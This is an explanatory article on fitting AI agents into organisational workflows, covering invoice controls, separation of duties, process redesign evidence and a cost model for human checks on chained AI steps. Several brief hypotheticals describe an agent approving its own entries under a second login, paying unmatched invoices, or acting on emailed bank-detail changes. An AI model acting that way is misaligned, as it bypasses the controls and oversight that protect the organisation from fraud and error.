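# Integrating AI agents into existing organisations: workflow design, oversight and accountability

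## What does it mean for an AI agent to work within an organisation's processes?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools as well as produce text. Companies and public bodies now use agents to answer customers, change software, sort claims and pay bills. People did this work before, following processes that set the order of the steps and who signed off on what. Those processes largely determine whether an agent's output is useful and who is accountable when it is wrong.

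A workflow is the ordered steps, decisions and handovers that get a piece of work done. An institution is an organisation or profession, such as a hospital or accountancy, together with the lasting rules, roles and expectations that govern its work. A control is a rule or check that prevents or detects error and abuse, such as a second signature on a payment. Auditors also use the word more broadly. *An Introduction to Internal Control*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), defines internal control as the whole system of rules and procedures an organisation uses to run efficiently, report accurately and obey the law. For agents, individual checks matter more than the whole system, because an agent can skip an individual check.

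A chatbot, asked about an unpaid bill, writes an answer, and a person then does something about it or doesn't. Older rule-based automation does act, but along a path that a programmer laid down in advance: if the invoice total equals the order total, release the payment, otherwise put the invoice in a queue. An agent starts from a goal, such as settling this month's invoices, and a set of tools, perhaps a mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment portal. The underlying AI model picks an action, software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it. Fixed rules break on the case nobody foresaw, but they break in a predictable place. An agent may well get through that case, and the price is that nobody chose its route beforehand. (The boundaries are blurry. A chatbot that can issue refunds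 is an agent, and some products sold as agents are mostly fixed scripts.)

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that treating an agent as a new clerk is as much a mistake as treating it as a neutral tool. Agents split up work, hand it over and repeat routines, much as people do, but employment, professional identity and moral responsibility do not keep them doing so. A reviewing agent reviews because a prompt, a permission or a validation rule calls for it. Much of what keeps a human clerk careful is not written into the procedure, so it is lost when an agent takes the procedure over. Accountability does not pass to the agent either, so if a law firm has agents review contracts, its lawyers still answer for the advice.

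### A supplier's invoice

Suppose a company has ordered forty chairs and the supplier sends a bill. Five steps lie between the bill and the money.

| Step | What happens | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A clerk or program takes the supplier, amount, date and bank details from the invoice | Wrong amounts, invented suppliers, a second copy of an old bill |
| Match | The clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record | Paying for chairs that nobody ordered, that never came, or that cost less |
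| Code | The clerk assigns the cost to an account and a budget | False accounts, money spent on a purpose it was not meant for |
| Approve | Someone with authority, who did not enter the invoice, agrees to pay | Fraud by one insider, honest slips that the first person missed |
| Pay | The finance office releases the money and records it | Payment twice, to the wrong account, or without approval |

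Accountants call the full comparison in the matching step a three-way match. According to the University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an invoice that disagrees with the order or the receipt goes into an exceptions folder, and payment stops until someone resolves the difference. For contracted services with a regular monthly charge, the university asks for one receipt at the start of the financial year and afterwards compares only two documents. Departments must tell the payments office if the supplier stops delivering, and for the rest of the year the university relies on those reports to avoid paying for services it hasn't received.

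The checklist in AGA's *Procurement and Payables/Disbursements* (2015), written for American government accountants, covers whether staff verify that a new supplier exists, whether only authorised employees can change the supplier file, whether the person signing a cheque sees the supporting papers first, and whether anyone looks for orders that a buyer has split to stay below an approval limit. It also lists four duties that different people should hold: authorising a transaction, recording it, keeping the assets, and later comparing the records with the assets. The main principle is separation of duties, the rule that no single actor may both make and approve a consequential transaction. A thief then needs an accomplice, which most people hesitate to look for, and a second person has a chance to catch innocent mistakes.

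A rule that a second person must approve each transaction can fail even when everyone appears to follow it. The Ulster County Comptroller's *Cash Receipts Audit* (2016) describes a shared login, "NWS", that carried the authority for second approvals. An employee could enter a transaction under their own name and then approve it under the shared login, so the records would show two approvers even if one person had done both steps. An AI agent that holds several logins for convenience could do the same, only faster. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Village of Asharoken* (2026) notes that checking claims is often the last line of defence against improper payments, so if approval fails, there may be few later checks to catch the problem.

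### Work as written and work as done

The table describes the path an invoice should take. Researchers who study routines, the recurring patterns of action in organisations, have long doubted that such descriptions match what people actually do. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland separate a routine's "ostensive" aspect, the general pattern people mean by "paying an invoice", from its "performative" aspect, the specific actions of specific people on a given day. They treat these actions as a source of change in the routine, not just as sloppy execution of the general pattern. A written procedure is distinct from both aspects. In *Designing routines* (2008), Pentland and Feldman used a failed software implementation to argue that producing an artefact, such as a form, a manual or a program, is not the same as designing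 what people will do with it.

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) clearly illustrates the gap with conversations recorded and transcribed in an accounts payable office in the summer of 1979. The office had a seven-step procedure much like the one above. In one case, a supplier sent an overdue invoice for two items from an eight-item order, and the purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the file of paid invoices covered only two of them, neither of which was on the new invoice. Six items therefore seemed to be unpaid, yet the supplier billed for only two and said that paying for them would close the account.

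The clerk and her supervisor went through the supplier's folder together. The clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only the second page of a two-page bill. It listed three units for $156, too little to account for the $117 in tax. The missing first page must have billed the four other items, which the company had already paid for. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier, promise payment for the two outstanding items and ask for page one. The office then paid as though the file were complete and filled in the missing documents where it needed to.

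Suchman denies that this was fakery. The staff cared that the company paid what it owed and that a stranger could later see why. In her view, following the procedure consists of producing an orderly record from a messy case. The "smooth flow" in the manual is a result that clerks work towards, not a description of their work. This is a problem for agents because a repaired file shows seven tidy steps, and anyone who instructs or trains an agent from such files is teaching it a process that did not take place.

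This is a single episode in one office, and Suchman offered it as suggestive, but a larger study points the same way. Pentland, Hærem and Hillison, in *The (N)Ever-Changing World* (2011), analysed data on invoice processing in four organisations. They found hundreds of distinct sequences of action, which changed significantly over five months with no apparent outside cause and no sign that people were getting better at the job. Features of the routine itself, such as how experienced the participants were, explained the unusual sequences, while unusual invoices did not. More automation increased the variation under some circumstances, so installing software will not necessarily make a company's process match the manual.

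Written rules still have some influence. But according to Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), management's regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, and convention mostly governs that practice. A convention is behaviour that a group has come to expect of its members because it solves a coordination problem.

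### Too literal, or too effective

An agent handling Suchman's overdue invoice by the written procedure alone would stop at the fourth step, which is to match the invoice with the waiting purchase order. There is no purchase order, so the agent would pass the case to a person. That is safe, and it is fine if such cases are rare. If they are common, the agent has taken over only the part of the job that was already easy. An agent that treated the files as accurate would do worse, because it would report six unpaid items and might set aside money for four that the company had already bought.

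An agent whose goal is to clear overdue bills would pay the same invoice, because the delivery record shows that the goods came, the files show no payment for them, and the supplier is complaining. The company did owe for those two items, so this agent produces a better outcome than the literal one and saves two people an afternoon. But it did not establish whether the supplier's claim was legitimate, and that omission will cost the company money when a supplier sends an illegitimate claim.

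The clerks also skipped a step, since they paid without a complete file. But they had first used the page number and the tax to establish what the missing papers would have shown, and they then took on the job of repairing the record. A workaround is a way of getting work done that bypasses the official procedure or tool. It can preserve the purpose of a control or defeat it, and the two look alike from outside. Agents built on current models may well be able to spot a tax figure that does not fit. Whether an agent looks for one depends on whether anybody has told it what the purchase order is for, and whether it should then pay on substitute evidence depends on what it is authorised to do.

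Controls that nobody has written down are harder to guard. *Vignette 1*, a summary of fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock in a catering firm, describes invoices that collected stamps, initials, signatures and codes as they moved round the office. A worker could see almost at a glance what had been done to an invoice, by whom and when, and people at neighbouring desks could oversee and overhear each other's work. This gave colleagues a chance to notice something odd, but a manual is unlikely to list that as a check. Similarly, a clerk might always ring a supplier, on a number she has used for years, before she changes its bank details. If the written procedure doesn't require the call, an agent that updates the details from an email and pays within the minute breaks no rule, but it removes the company's best protection against a common fraud.

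Suchman concluded from her case that a designer can either treat office work as step-by-step instructions, which leaves people to do the interpreting before they enter anything into the system, or build a system that helps them interpret. She thought full automation of such work was neither possible nor desirable. An agent that can search a folder and write to a supplier gives some reason to doubt that full automation is impossible, but it has little bearing on whether it is desirable.

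### Coal faces, scanners and control rooms

Ideas from three older studies recur in the debate about agents. The earliest is a 1951 paper on coal mining by Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Britain's newly nationalised mines had more machinery, but productivity was not keeping pace and absenteeism averaged 20%. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, managers had divided the work into one-man-one-task roles and left coordination to supervisors, who had become coercive. At the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, Bamforth found small groups of miners who swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. They had high output, few accidents and low absence. The men had proposed the staffing arrangements, adapting practices from before mechanisation.

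Trist concluded that a workplace is a *sociotechnical system*, meaning that its results depend on the fit between the equipment and the way people organise around it, so neither can be designed well alone. The comparison was not a clean experiment, because better roof control had made a different, "shortwall" technique possible in that seam and the local manager favoured the scheme. Still, it is enough to show that equipment does not determine a single way of organising the people around it.

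In a related 1986 study, Stephen Barley observed radiology departments in two hospitals as each began using the same type of CT scanner. In both, the scanner unsettled established relations between the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists who operated it, but the two departments ended up organised differently. Liu cites the study for the idea that technology can "occasion" new social orders at work, a verb that is rightly weaker than "cause". Similarly, the same invoice agent may leave clerks with more say at one company and less at another.

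*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about people who supervise automatic systems, mainly in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, partly because they regard human operators as unreliable, and then leave those same operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. This gives operators two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Operators lose skill without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual is happening and they need more skill than average. Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

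Bainbridge's most uncomfortable irony is that a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then expect the operator to check those decisions. She also saw that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think when the instructions fall short. Not all of this applies to offices, because an invoice, unlike a reactor fault, can usually wait an hour while somebody reads the file. But the loss of skill does carry over, as does the odd collection of tasks left to people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, finds the same pattern in a study of staff at the AI company Anthropic. The agents spend more time waiting for human input than working, and people's jobs are shifting towards managing them.

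### Three ways round a process

Talk of "bypassing the process" runs together three different events, with different people at fault and different remedies.

An agent can bypass a control, for example by making a payment without the required match or by using one login to approve what it entered under another. When this happens, the organisation has to ask what the agent was able to do and whether anyone had identified the control.

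Staff can bypass the official tool. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators ran the process by hand at night unless a manager was there to stop them. She connected this with skill and status, because an operator who only monitors has a boring and very responsible job, with no chance to maintain the skills it requires. In an office, a clerk might similarly process invoices by hand or with an AI tool that the company has not approved. The clerk may be protecting a bad habit, or may have noticed that the official agent makes mistakes.

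Management can also bypass the people who know the work. In Trist's account, engineers designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and everyone concerned accepted this as the rule without considering the harm to the people involved. With AI agents, this happens when a project team builds from the procedure manual and never sits with the clerk who knows what the manual leaves out. This kind of bypass is the hardest to see because it breaks no rule and leaves no trace in any log. Rebuilding the whole process does not fix it if the people who know the work are still excluded.

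One kind of failure can lead to another. An invoice agent designed from the manual will stop whenever a purchase order is missing, and clerks with payment deadlines will find another way to pay. If managers respond to the backlog by loosening the agent's permissions, it can start paying invoices without matching them to purchase orders.

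## Should the agent fit the process, or should the process be rebuilt?

A company that wants an agent to handle invoices can keep its five-step process and give the agent some of the steps, or it can ask whether it still needs all five. The second option is process redesign, which means changing a workflow's steps, roles or approvals. Most companies have so far chosen the first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform core processes and products, while the rest gain some efficiency but leave their underlying operations unchanged.

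### The case for keeping the process

An established process usually does more than its manual lists, and much of this goes unnoticed while things go well. Some steps fulfil legal duties. A benefits office may have to show a court who decided a claim, on what papers and with what authority, so a signature that delays every case by a day also provides this evidence. Other steps are controls. A second approver who has agreed with the first for three years looks redundant, because nobody can count the frauds that the second check deterred. A redesign team that times each step and cuts those that never change the outcome will remove this check early on.

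Staff also know things that the files leave out, as in Suchman's example of the clerks and the missing page. A team that rebuilds the process from scratch can easily lose this knowledge. If the company instead puts the agent into the existing process, the people who understand the exceptions are still there when the agent gets one wrong.

Keeping the process also makes the agent easier to judge. A company that has an agent read its invoices and changes nothing else can compare errors and delays before and after. If it also merges two departments and drops an approval, it won't know which change helped, and it will have no old procedure to return to if the agent fails.

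Finally, a workflow that depends on an AI model usually needs rework when the model changes. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month, while 13% found it almost effortless. Agents in old processes need this rework too, but the amount presumably grows with the number of steps that rely on how one particular model behaves.

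### The case for rebuilding it

The argument for redesign starts with the fact that speeding up a step saves little time if the step is a small part of the process. Suppose an invoice spends ten days in the company, two being read and matched and eight waiting for approval and payment. An agent that reads and matches ten times as fast cuts the total to 8.2 days, and even an infinitely fast agent would only cut it to eight. In general, if a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

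If managers can approve a hundred invoices a day, an agent that prepares three hundred mainly lengthens the queue for approval. Companies do try to relieve bottlenecks. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which summarises an MIT working group's research at more than twenty companies, lists them among the common problems to which companies applied generative AI. But relieving one bottleneck exposes the next, and eventually that is an approval rule or a boundary between departments, which no tool can change by itself.

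Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor at MIT, made the classic case for rebuilding processes in "Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990. He complained that companies were using computers to speed up procedures that predated computers. In his best-known example, Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America and hoped that better software would cut the number by a fifth. Its managers then found that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same job with five people.

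Ford's clerks spent much of their time on cases where the order, the delivery record and the invoice disagreed, so Ford stopped using invoices. Buyers entered each order in a shared database, and a clerk at the loading dock accepted a delivery only if it matched an outstanding order. Accepting it triggered payment. The new system compared three items across two documents, whereas the accounts office had compared fourteen across three. Hammer reported a 75% cut in headcount.

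Ford removed a step here but kept the control. Someone still checked that the company had ordered the goods and that they had arrived, but now at the dock, where a wrong delivery could be sent straight back. Ford did become more dependent on the order being right, since there would be no supplier's bill to check it against. A redesign can therefore keep the protection a process provides without keeping the process itself.

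In *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (MIT Sloan, October 2026), MIT professors Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue that asking which tasks to hand over made sense when AI helped with single tasks. Now that agents can carry out large parts of a workflow, Kellogg and Ramakrishnan want managers to redesign the workflow around what agents do well, and to use the time saved to develop new products and markets as well as to cut costs. Because each redesign needs a substantial investment, they advise choosing a small number of valuable workflows, using criteria that include compliance risk and the organisation's readiness.

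The record of the 1990s justifies that caution. In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and James Champy gave what they called an unscientific estimate that 50% to 70% of re-engineering efforts did not achieve the dramatic results intended. This is a guess, and a company can miss a dramatic goal and still end up better off. But in the same year Hall, Rosenthal and Wade described in the *Harvard Business Review* redesigns that had greatly improved a single process but barely changed the results of the business unit around it. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the process as the part and the business unit as the whole. By 1996 Hammer had conceded that, as an engineer, he had paid too little attention to the people involved.

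### An experiment with 515 startups

Most evidence on this question comes from companies that chose how to use AI, so it is hard to tell whether good results came from those choices or from the companies already being good. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, avoided that problem with a randomised field experiment on 515 high-growth startups. They tested whether firms are held back by what they call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where AI can create value in a firm's production process.

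*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which every startup received credits to spend on AI models, access to the leading ones, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how AI-native companies had reorganised their workflows, teams and business models. The control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship instead.

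| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 44% more, mainly in product development and strategy |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Winning paying customers | 18% more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The case studies describe large effects. One startup built a chain of AI steps that classified contracts, checked compliance and priced bids. During the ten-week programme, it went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers without hiring technical staff. Another, in field services, replaced the sequence of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a sequence of AI modules.

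Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the 1.9 times figure does not describe the typical treated firm, which may have gained much less. And when firms start with almost no revenue, a few customers can separate an outstanding startup from an ordinary one.

Kim, Kim and Koning randomised which firms learned how others had reorganised, not which firms rebuilt a process. The treated firms may therefore have done better because they reorganised, found more uses for AI, or picked better ones. The experiment is strong evidence for searching widely before settling on a chatbot, but weaker evidence for rebuilding an existing process, since many of these firms can't have had much of one.

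### Older organisations

For the same reason, the result may not carry over to a hospital or a ministry. A startup that builds an AI billing chain is writing its first procedure, but a hospital that changes how it orders drugs also needs changes to the nurses' shift pattern and to the procedures of the pharmacy, the insurers and the regulator, all of which assume the old process.

It also matters how evenly the gains are spread. An investor with shares in five hundred startups is happy if a few do brilliantly and most do no better than before, because the winners pay for the rest. A hospital can't make up for a dangerous ward with a brilliant one. When a ministry wrongly stops a benefit, it harms someone who never agreed to the experiment, whereas a startup that misprices a bid bears the loss itself.

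For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with performance records for tens of thousands of businesses. They found a "J-curve", in which productivity falls after a firm adopts a technology and later rises above its starting level.

In McElheran and colleagues' simplest comparison, a plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs. A second method, which tries to separate the effect of adoption from the kind of plant that adopts, gave a loss of roughly 44%. That figure applies to businesses whose adoption depended on the particular factor the method uses, and the researchers do not treat it as typical of digitally advanced firms. They also observed the disruption directly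 in plants that used AI, which held more half-finished stock, bought more robots and shed workers.

Afterwards, the early adopters that survived grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Plants without AI in firms that used it elsewhere also appeared to benefit, so a company that audits only the plant with the new system may undercount the gains.

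Older plants accounted for much of the early loss, and about half of their productivity loss can be explained by their dropping structured management practices that had previously worked. This is the study's strongest evidence for keeping the existing process. The practices were similar to lean production, which depends on making problems visible and letting workers deal with exceptions as they arise. Some plants seem to have discarded part of what made them productive when they adopted AI. The link is statistical, however, and a badly run plant might both abandon good habits and buy AI in desperation. The AI was also mostly not agents, since the data end in 2022 and the survey defined AI as machines that predict, recommend or decide. But agents don't obviously make it safer to discard the way a workforce handles exceptions.

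### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is closer to current practice. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic's economics team conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, according to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the companies ranged from AI startups to century-old firms and included manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies.

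The uses that interviewees valued most tended to require the most organisational change. Presentation helpers and quick data queries ranked near the bottom. A hotel services operations director offered a plausible explanation, that individual employees have no authority to change the work. An employee with an AI assistant can finish their own tasks faster but cannot, for example, reroute an approval.

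虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes several of these reorganisations. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from start to finish. Others merged the jobs of finding, winning and looking after customers. At a construction company, a project manager used to ring every site each morning and compile a daily progress report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about the project's more important problems. The manager lost only one task and the organisation chart stayed the same, but the job is substantially different.

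The gains went mostly to employers. Of the uses whose results interviewees described, 55% increased the company's output or improved its products, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees, mostly by sparing them tedious work. Only 1% gave staff more time off. Another 19% or so produced no business value, and in about a quarter of those cases reviewing the AI's work took as much time as the AI had saved. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and nine had cut outsourcing contracts, but only two had eliminated jobs outright through automation.

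This division of the gains helps explain the obstacles. In a tally by the news site The Decoder, relayed by AI Founders, interviewees mentioned an excess of AI output to review 49 times, resistance from employees 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times. Sceptical customers came up 13 times and regulation four. The ranking understates how serious a problem resistance is for redesign, because the new process often needs the knowledge of the people who resist. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would amount to building their own coffin. The low count for regulation is weak evidence that rules seldom obstruct redesign, because companies may have kept AI away from their most regulated work.

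Top-down automation failed in several ways. One law firm's central team built applications that the intended users hardly touched. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report on the study, describes another case. A developer at a law firm took less than a week to build an agent for conflict-of-interest checks, which establish whether a new client's interests clash with an existing one's. Lawyers could ask for a check in plain language, and the agent would run the necessary software. But the new arrangement moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who run the checks. The staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and returned to the old process.

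A different company had an agent compare applications with company policy before a person reviewed them. Managers expected each reviewer to handle twice as many cases and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a review in two minutes, while others still took over ten. The reviewers did not see why they should do double the work, and managers ended up considering gift cards as an incentive. The company had planned its staffing around the agent but had offered the reviewers nothing for working differently.

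Tools that staff built for themselves failed less visibly. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reached the right investment funds, a job that could take 80 hours because it meant comparing records across dozens of systems. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the full version needed an outside supplier to build it, and months later nobody was using the tool. Elsewhere, one team replaced a product that cost $10,000 a year, and another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace, but someone has to maintain such tools. A law firm's operations director abandoned a home-made recruitment tracker after working out that commercial ones cost $30 to $100 a month.

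Speeding up one step of a process gains little if another step can't keep up. One equipment manufacturer, for example, could easily have used AI to translate its product interface into ten languages, but it dropped the idea because it had no customer service staff who spoke them.

All of this evidence comes from customers of Anthropic, which ran the study and sells the product. Its researchers chose the companies for variety, not as a representative sample, and interviewees reported the value of each use themselves. The main finding could also have cause and effect reversed, because managers reorganise around uses that already look promising. Few managers who have reorganised a department will tell an interviewer that it was pointless. The failures are more convincing than the successes, because neither Anthropic nor its customers had much reason to exaggerate them.

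Anthropic has also reorganised itself, and it has better data on its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. The company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts, until it was limited by how much of the agents' output people could read. Few other employers can copy these conditions, because Anthropic's workforce builds the technology and its engineers get new models early.

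### Adoption, profit and four large companies

AI use has spread much further than profit from it. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives said that most companies have yet to work out what to do after giving staff AI tools.

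The flat profit figure is consistent with three explanations, so it doesn't prove that companies must redesign their processes. The first is that companies may need to redesign to profit from AI, and few have redesigned much. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for workflows with several stages, but only 16% use them for processes that cross functions or run from end to end. The second is the J-curve, which also predicts weak early profits. The third is simpler: many uses of AI aren't worth much.

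*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of leaders expected companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, while 16% said they were prepared. Lazzaro also interviewed executives at four companies that a *Fortune* survey had ranked high for their use of agents.

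Two of them had at first aimed for many agents. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents before its chief information officer decided that the count was not very informative and focused on whole business processes instead. Salesforce cut its agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started more narrowly. Its managers looked for high-volume workflows with a lot of manual effort and data suited to agents, and they are now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most notable is sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, the company used agents to process invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. Its chief information officer called the saving significant, but it is an unstated fraction of the cost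 of handling those invoices. The company sets performance targets for each process to avoid misjudging the results.

Adobe used agents to rework an internal help desk for more than 30,000 employees. Toni Vanwinkle, who co-chairs its AI work, wants to know what the time saved led to, such as whether a salesperson closed a deal sooner.

These are successful companies chosen for being advanced, and Adobe and Salesforce sell agents, so their experience can't show how often redesign works. It does suggest that picking a few processes and measuring the result is a better start than distributing agents widely. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan also recommend this, and someone who favours keeping the existing process could agree with it.

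### What remains in dispute

The two positions still differ over steps that nobody can explain. Someone inclined to rebuild will remove such a step and see what happens, while someone inclined to keep the process will leave it until they find out what it was for. How quickly a mistake would show is probably a better guide than either instinct. Trial and error works when mistakes show quickly, as at Ford's loading dock, where a mismatch between order and delivery came to light while the driver was still there. It doesn't suit a check on changes to suppliers' bank details, because a company that removes one may notice nothing for two years and then lose a great deal of money in an afternoon.

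They also disagree about early losses. The redesigners see the dip in the J-curve as an investment, so a manager who gives up partway through takes the losses and misses the gains. But if half the loss at older plants is associated with abandoning good practices, some of the dip may be damage that waiting will not repair. During the dip, the two look much the same. A manager can at least list the practices that have stopped since the agent arrived and check whether anything now does the job of each one.

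They also disagree about where a modest start leads. One side sees fitting the agent to the process as a sensible first stage of rebuilding it. An agent that works inside the old process and passes on what it can't handle gives the company a record of exceptions, which redesign teams usually lack. The other side fears that the rebuild will never happen, because the agent will do just well enough for managers to lose interest, while software and habits built around the old steps become harder to change. The many small, low-value tools in *Working with AI* are consistent with that fear, though some of those jobs may simply have been small.

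None of these studies randomly assigned established organisations to either fit an agent to an existing process or rebuild the process around it. A tax authority or a bank with many similar branches could run such a trial, and would need to measure errors and fraud as well as speed. The trial should also run longer than the startups' ten-week programme, because one that short could easily end before the branches that rebuilt their processes had recovered from the dip.

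## Which steps should an agent do, and where should a person check?

Whether a company keeps its old process or rebuilds it, somebody has to decide which steps the agent does and where a person checks the result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that the cost of using AI on one step depends on who does the steps before and after it. It can therefore be a mistake to go through the steps one by one and give the agent each one that it does more cheaply than a clerk.

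### Manual, augmented and automated steps

Demirer and colleagues treat a process as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be completed. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI in m minutes. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. Writing the request and checking the answer take c minutes per attempt, the AI succeeds with probability q, and the person tries again until it succeeds. An augmented step therefore takes c/q minutes on average. For example, an AI that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts, which take 2c minutes.

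In an automated step, AI does the work and nobody looks at the output. This happens only inside an AI chain, meaning adjacent steps done by AI in one run, with a person checking only the final output. The last step of a chain is augmented and all the earlier ones are automated. Since the run succeeds only if every step does, a chain of n steps has an expected cost of

c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c is the time needed to check step n. Verification, which means checking whether the output is correct before anyone uses it, is therefore a fixed cost per chain. Another step adds nothing to the time each check takes, but it makes each run more likely to fail.

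The formula generously assumes that steps fail independently, AI time costs nothing, the person's check catches every failure, and checking the result of ten steps takes no longer than checking the last one alone. On the last assumption, Demirer and colleagues reply that chaining would still save time if each extra step added less checking time than the step would take on its own.

### A simplified invoice

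In this simplified example with invented numbers, an invoice must be read, matched and coded. Each step takes a clerk 20 minutes by hand, and each check takes 10 minutes. The example assumes that AI time counts as zero, the clerk reruns failed attempts, and every check catches every failure. Approval stays outside these three steps to preserve the separation of duties.

| Arrangement | Minutes at 90% success per step | Minutes at 50% |
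|---|---|---|
| Clerk does all three steps | 60 | 60 |
| Agent does all three, clerk checks each one | 33.3 | 60 |
| Agent does all three in a chain, clerk checks the end | 13.7 | 80 |
| Agent reads and codes, clerk matches | 42.2 | 60 |

At 90%, separate checks cost 3 × 10/0.9 = 33.3 minutes. The chain succeeds in 0.9³ = 72.9% of runs, so one final check costs 10/0.729 = 13.7 minutes. At 50% the order reverses, because only one run in eight gets through all three steps and the clerk spends 80 minutes, mostly on rejecting bad runs. The two arrangements cost the same when 30/q = 10/q³, which puts the crossover near 58%. (Around that point it is cheaper still to chain two steps and check the third separately, at about 47 minutes against 52.)

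Matching is the step most likely to stay with the clerk, since it is where purchase orders go missing. Keeping it manual raises the total at 90% from 13.7 minutes to 42.2. The matching itself accounts for 20 of the extra 28.5 minutes. The other 8.5 arise because the agent's two steps are no longer adjacent, so each needs its own check. If the company could code invoices before matching them, the agent could chain reading and coding. This small process redesign would cut the total to 32.3 minutes without the agent getting better at any step.

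The assumption that checks are perfect matters more when there is a single check at the end of the chain than when each step is checked separately. If every check caught nine failures in ten, about 3.6% of invoices that passed a single final check would be wrong, compared with 3.3% with three checks. But a clerk who looks only at the account code may not notice that the agent misread the supplier two steps earlier. If the final check caught only half the failures, nearly 16% of accepted invoices would be wrong. Real reviewers miss errors, so a company should find out what its final check can detect before it removes the others.

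Rerunning also helps less than the formula implies. If the purchase order doesn't exist, for example, every run will fail for the same reason.

### Why the neighbours matter

Economists usually assign work by comparative advantage, which here means giving each step to the person or the AI, whichever does it at lower cost. Demirer and colleagues construct a case where this rule fails badly.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per check | AI success |
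|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do A and B and the AI should do C, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes on average. About three runs in four fail, mostly because the AI is bad at B, but each failure takes only the four minutes needed to check C. Doing B by hand would break the chain and bring back the time-consuming work on A. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the four-minute check revealing the AI's mistakes in B, which it makes 70% of the time.

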